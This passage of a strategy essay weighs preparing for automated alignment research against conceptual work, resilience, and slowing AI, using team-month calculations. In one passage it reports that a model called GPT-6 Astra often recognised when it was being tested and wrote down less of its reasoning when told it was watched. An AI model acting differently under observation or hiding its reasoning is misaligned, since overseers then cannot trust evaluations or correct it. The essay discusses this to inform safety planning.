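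In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to favour present problems. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it without having predicted it. Many of the defences they favour lie outside the AI model. A good email filter stops a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and keeps working if the attacker switches to a model with no safeguards.

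Resilience is a good answer to nearsightedness because it doesn't require anyone to know what the dangerous system will look like. It also has funding. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, describes its safety programme as "AI resilience", covering biological and cyber defence, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. But the programme had only three publicly named staff and, by the start of November, hadn't published a list of the grants it said in June it was finalising. It seems to be short of staff, like everyone else.

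Visible damage attracts resources even when nobody is thinking ahead, as OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack shows. But customers and journalists won't complain in 2027 that a company has no reviewers ready for research that AI will produce in 2029. So one more researcher probably adds more to preparation than to repairs, except where a repair needs skills that very few people have.

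Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on slow change. A society that learns from each incident needs several incidents, with time between them to respond. If AI goes from automating research to being uncontrollable in a year, there might be time to learn from two or three. Someone who thinks the chance of this is 5% can reasonably follow their advice and ignore that period, but at 30% it would be odd to have every researcher work on defenses like email filters.

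Some work satisfies both those who would prepare now and those who would adapt later. Stockpiles of protective equipment and better locks on data centres make society more resilient whatever AI does, and they take a long time to put in place, which is a reason to start early.

### Doing the conceptual work directly

People who doubt that AI can do the conceptual part of alignment accept that the future matters most, but they think that preparing AI for research it can't do wastes years in which people could have done that research themselves. If a question needs five years of human thought, a 12-month window is too short, however many agents are running. The evidence from 2026 supports their view so far, since experts rejected both papers that agents wrote without a score to guide them.

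Funders have begun to pay for this work. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. Astral Codex Ten calls the work "un-automatable" and recommends the institute to mathematicians who wonder what AI has left for them to do.

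Conceptual work also suits people outside the big companies, because it needs less computing power than large experiments. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives this kind of independence as a reason for its grant to the Alignment Project. UK AISI has announced the project's first 60 awards.

The new research organisation Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is betting that theory will be one of the easier things to automate. Resolution claims in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that aim to improve a metric. It plans to put researchers and large amounts of AI reasoning on the same problems, without large training runs. Of its grant, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how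 well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

One part of alignment theory could be nearly ready to automate while another part can't be automated. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a monitor will catch every agent of a certain kind. AI agents can search for the proof, and software can check each step. But no proof will settle whether the agents that a company trains are of that kind. Somebody has to choose a definition that is simple enough to reason about and close enough to the truth to matter, and the case for human work now is strongest for this part of the theory.

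One safety researcher sorted technical work much as the commenter on the 2025 forum post did. The researcher suspected that their own work on detecting unusual behaviour inside models could wait, and thought it more useful to decide now what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, because AI agents could then search for such explanations.

The researcher suggested changing the mix of research only to some extent, for two reasons. It is hard to develop concepts without doing some experiments, even ones that an agent could do better later, and the researcher didn't trust their own forecasts of what AI would automate first. This caution seems wise, because the researchers who can tell a good definition from a bad one mostly learned to do so by running experiments.

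Even someone who expects that AI will never be able to do conceptual work has a reason to prepare, because automating other tasks could free people to do more of it. Suppose ten researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and watching experiments, which leaves the equivalent of four full-time people for conceptual work. If agents took over those tasks, all ten could do conceptual work full time, and the team would do two and a half times as much of it without hiring anyone. The researchers would have to spend some of the time they gained checking the agents' work. But METR finds it hard to hire, so this may be the easiest way to gain the equivalent of more experienced researchers.

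### Slowing AI down instead

Campaigners for a halt go further and think that automated alignment will fail, so people who prepare for it are working on the wrong plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any AI clever enough to solve alignment will be too dangerous to rely on.

Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If researchers can't establish whether this year's model is safe, they have little reason to trust a later one with research on its successor.

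The break-even calculation depends heavily on this belief, because it assumes that research done in the window will be worth having. If there is only one chance in ten that people could trust the results, the optimist's six team-months fall to 0.6, and almost no preparation that takes a team more than two or three weeks is worthwhile. Someone who holds this view and still prepares for automated alignment is making a mistake by their own standards.

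Their alternative has gained support. In September 2026, the columnist Ezra Klein called in the New York Times for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists this among several contributions to the debate. Members of Congress have made several proposals to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research. MIRI will hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people promise to come.

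People who favour preparation can answer that a halt might not happen, and that some preparation would then be worth having even if it was unlikely to work. If a halt does happen, someone still has to use the extra time well. If developers didn't improve their ways of checking AI research during a five-year moratorium, they would face the same problem afterwards, and they would probably have more chips.

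The two plans also compete for fewer people than one might expect. Marches need organisers and bills need lawyers, few of whom would otherwise design tests for monitors. Signing MIRI's pledge takes only a minute of a researcher's time.

Preparation does compete with other work for staff inside AI companies, who have technical skill and some influence over what their employer does. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) summarises Wiblin's advice that they ask whether their current project is their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or stop it going badly, and move immediately if it isn't. Zabel thinks that how these employees use their voice may matter more than anything else they do at work. Their influence lasts only until AI can do their jobs, whereas good metrics might last longer. So employees whose managers listen to them should probably speak up before working on metrics.

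The two plans can also conflict politically. A law banning all automated AI research would also ban automated safety research, but an exception for safety research would give companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety.

Some campaigners also worry that preparation gives companies an excuse, because a company with a detailed plan for automated alignment can tell regulators that it has the problem under control. This could happen, but companies already have an excuse they prefer, which is competition. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Companies could still use that excuse if they had no plan for automated alignment.

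### Where the same work counts twice

The calculation so far counts every month of preparation as a month lost to work on present systems. This overstates the cost of preparation that involves testing and monitoring. For example, researchers need to measure Astra's tendency to notice when it is being tested, and they will need to measure the same tendency in later models. A team that develops a good way to measure this improves work on present systems while also preparing for later ones.

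Suppose such a project takes a team three months, and saves other teams two months of work on present models within the year. On balance, it then takes one month from other work. The pessimist, who expected it to return only 1.8 team-months, should now go ahead, because that is more than the month given up. People with quite different views of the future can then agree on the same project, which also makes it easier to get a manager to approve it.

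The work that helps most today may also become outdated fastest. A test built around the quirks of this year's agents is quicker to write than one that works with any model, and it finds more faults in those agents. If choosing it halves the share of the work that is still usable in the window, the pessimist's return drops to 0.9, which is just too low to justify the project. The team could avoid this by spending a little longer on the general test.

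The overlap with present work is also uneven. Secure hardware, automated attacks on safeguards, and training in how to review agents' work all help with present systems, but written proposals for future research and access agreements for models that don't exist yet do not. A company that funds only the preparation that helps immediately will neglect these proposals and agreements while describing its programme as balanced. OpenAI's pledge, as restated in 2024, left room for this.

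### Where the same work speeds up capabilities

In other cases the calculation overstates the value of preparation. Software that lets a thousand agents run safety experiments will usually let them run capabilities experiments too. If such a tool let a safety team start two months sooner but also brought the next dangerous model forward by two months, the window would open and close two months earlier, and the team would have gained no time.

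Much smaller effects could make a project not worth doing. Suppose the optimist's three-month project returns six team-months, for a net gain of three, but the tool might leak to the capabilities side and shorten the window by a week. If 20 safety teams were working at ten times the normal pace when the window closed, they would lose about 50 team-months of research. The optimist gives the window a 50% chance of coming as expected, so the average loss from a leak would be 25 team-months. A 12% chance of a leak would therefore cancel the project's whole gain.

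The danger is smaller if many safety teams use the tool. If all 20 did, the optimist's return would be 120 team-months, and even a guaranteed loss of 25 team-months would be acceptable. So a private tool that helps one team is hardest to justify when capabilities researchers could borrow it. A public tool can be defensible if safety researchers are most likely to use it, though nobody can choose who downloads it.

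A common defence is that a company spending $50 billion a year on computing power doesn't need a nonprofit to show it how to run research agents. This is convincing for ordinary research software, but it also weakens the case for preparing that software. If companies already have it, their safety teams can use it too, and s is close to zero.

The defence is weaker for judgement, which the agents still lack. Capabilities researchers would also want exercises that test whether an automated researcher draws the right conclusion. A developer could train agents on these exercises, and an agent that learned to notice when half the security holes in an experiment don't work would probably also notice when a new training method only seems to help. The preparation that safety research needs most may therefore also be the kind that most speeds up other AI research.

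People who build such exercises can reduce the risk by using them to measure agents instead of training them. An outside evaluator could keep the questions private, run each new model on them and publish only the scores. A company could then use the scores to decide whether to trust an agent's research, without gaining a way to improve the agent. Developers would still learn from the scores that judgement was a weakness, but they already know that. Other items are safer because definitions of sabotage, trained reviewers and secure buildings do little to help anyone build a more capable model.
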